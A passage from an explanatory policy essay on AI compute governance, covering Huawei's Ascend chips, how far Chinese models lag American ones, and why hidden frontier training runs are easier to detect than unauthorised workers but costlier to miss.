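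These chips can train large models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei researchers trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the European Union's threshold and a ninth of the American one.

Chinese developers still seem to want Nvidia's chips, since they pay smugglers up to twice the normal price for them. But after Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. If Huawei can increase production, smuggling and offshore rental will matter less, and so will any rule that depends on American control of the chip supply.

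### What the Chinese lag reveals

The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026.

The lag is poor evidence that Chinese developers have nearly as much compute as American ones. A developer can catch up by using compute more efficiently, copying published methods or training on another model's answers. Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a model works in everyday use. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Amazon has far more compute than any Chinese start-up, so compute does not determine how models rank.

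The lag also can't show where the compute came from. A Chinese developer could have used H20s it bought legally, chips it rented in Malaysia, smuggled chips, Huawei chips or some mixture. Only records from the developer or its suppliers could establish which.

The lag does show that a developer outside the reach of American provider rules can build a near-frontier model within months. Because Kimi's weights are public, anyone can download the model and train it further with a small fraction of the original compute. A developer that wants a dangerous ability may therefore not need a frontier training run. Provider checks could still delay the most advanced models, but on this evidence the delay might be short.

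### Harder to hide, but worse to miss

A frontier run is much easier to find than an unauthorised worker:

| | One unauthorised worker | One run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Money involved | Perhaps $30,000 a year in wages | $174 million in rent, or $800 million to buy the chips |
| Physical trace | One more person at a workplace | About 45 megawatts of power for 90 days |
| Others like it | About 8 million in 2010 | A few companies, once or twice a year each |
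| If inspectors miss it | One person works without permission | One new model, which others may be able to copy |

The last row, by contrast, suggests that policing AI could be harder. Westat estimated that E-Verify caught fewer than half of unauthorised workers, so catching 95 per cent would be an enormous success. For AI, the same rate might not be enough. If there were 20 attempts at a hidden frontier run and inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. If inspectors had a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance of at least one success would still be 18 per cent.

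The danger may be smaller than these figures suggest. Twenty attempts is a lot when each costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a hidden run of today's size would probably produce a model much like those already on sale. How much a hidden run matters depends on how dangerous the most advanced models become, and people disagree about that far more than about the harm one unauthorised hire does.

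Secret training is also hard for a company to fund, because the company needs revenue from the model to pay for the chips and would have to explain where the model came from if it sold it. A government, by contrast, can use a model in secret, pay smugglers' prices and build its own data centre, and China can also make its own chips. Checks on commercial providers are therefore least likely to stop the developers most able to carry out a hidden frontier run.
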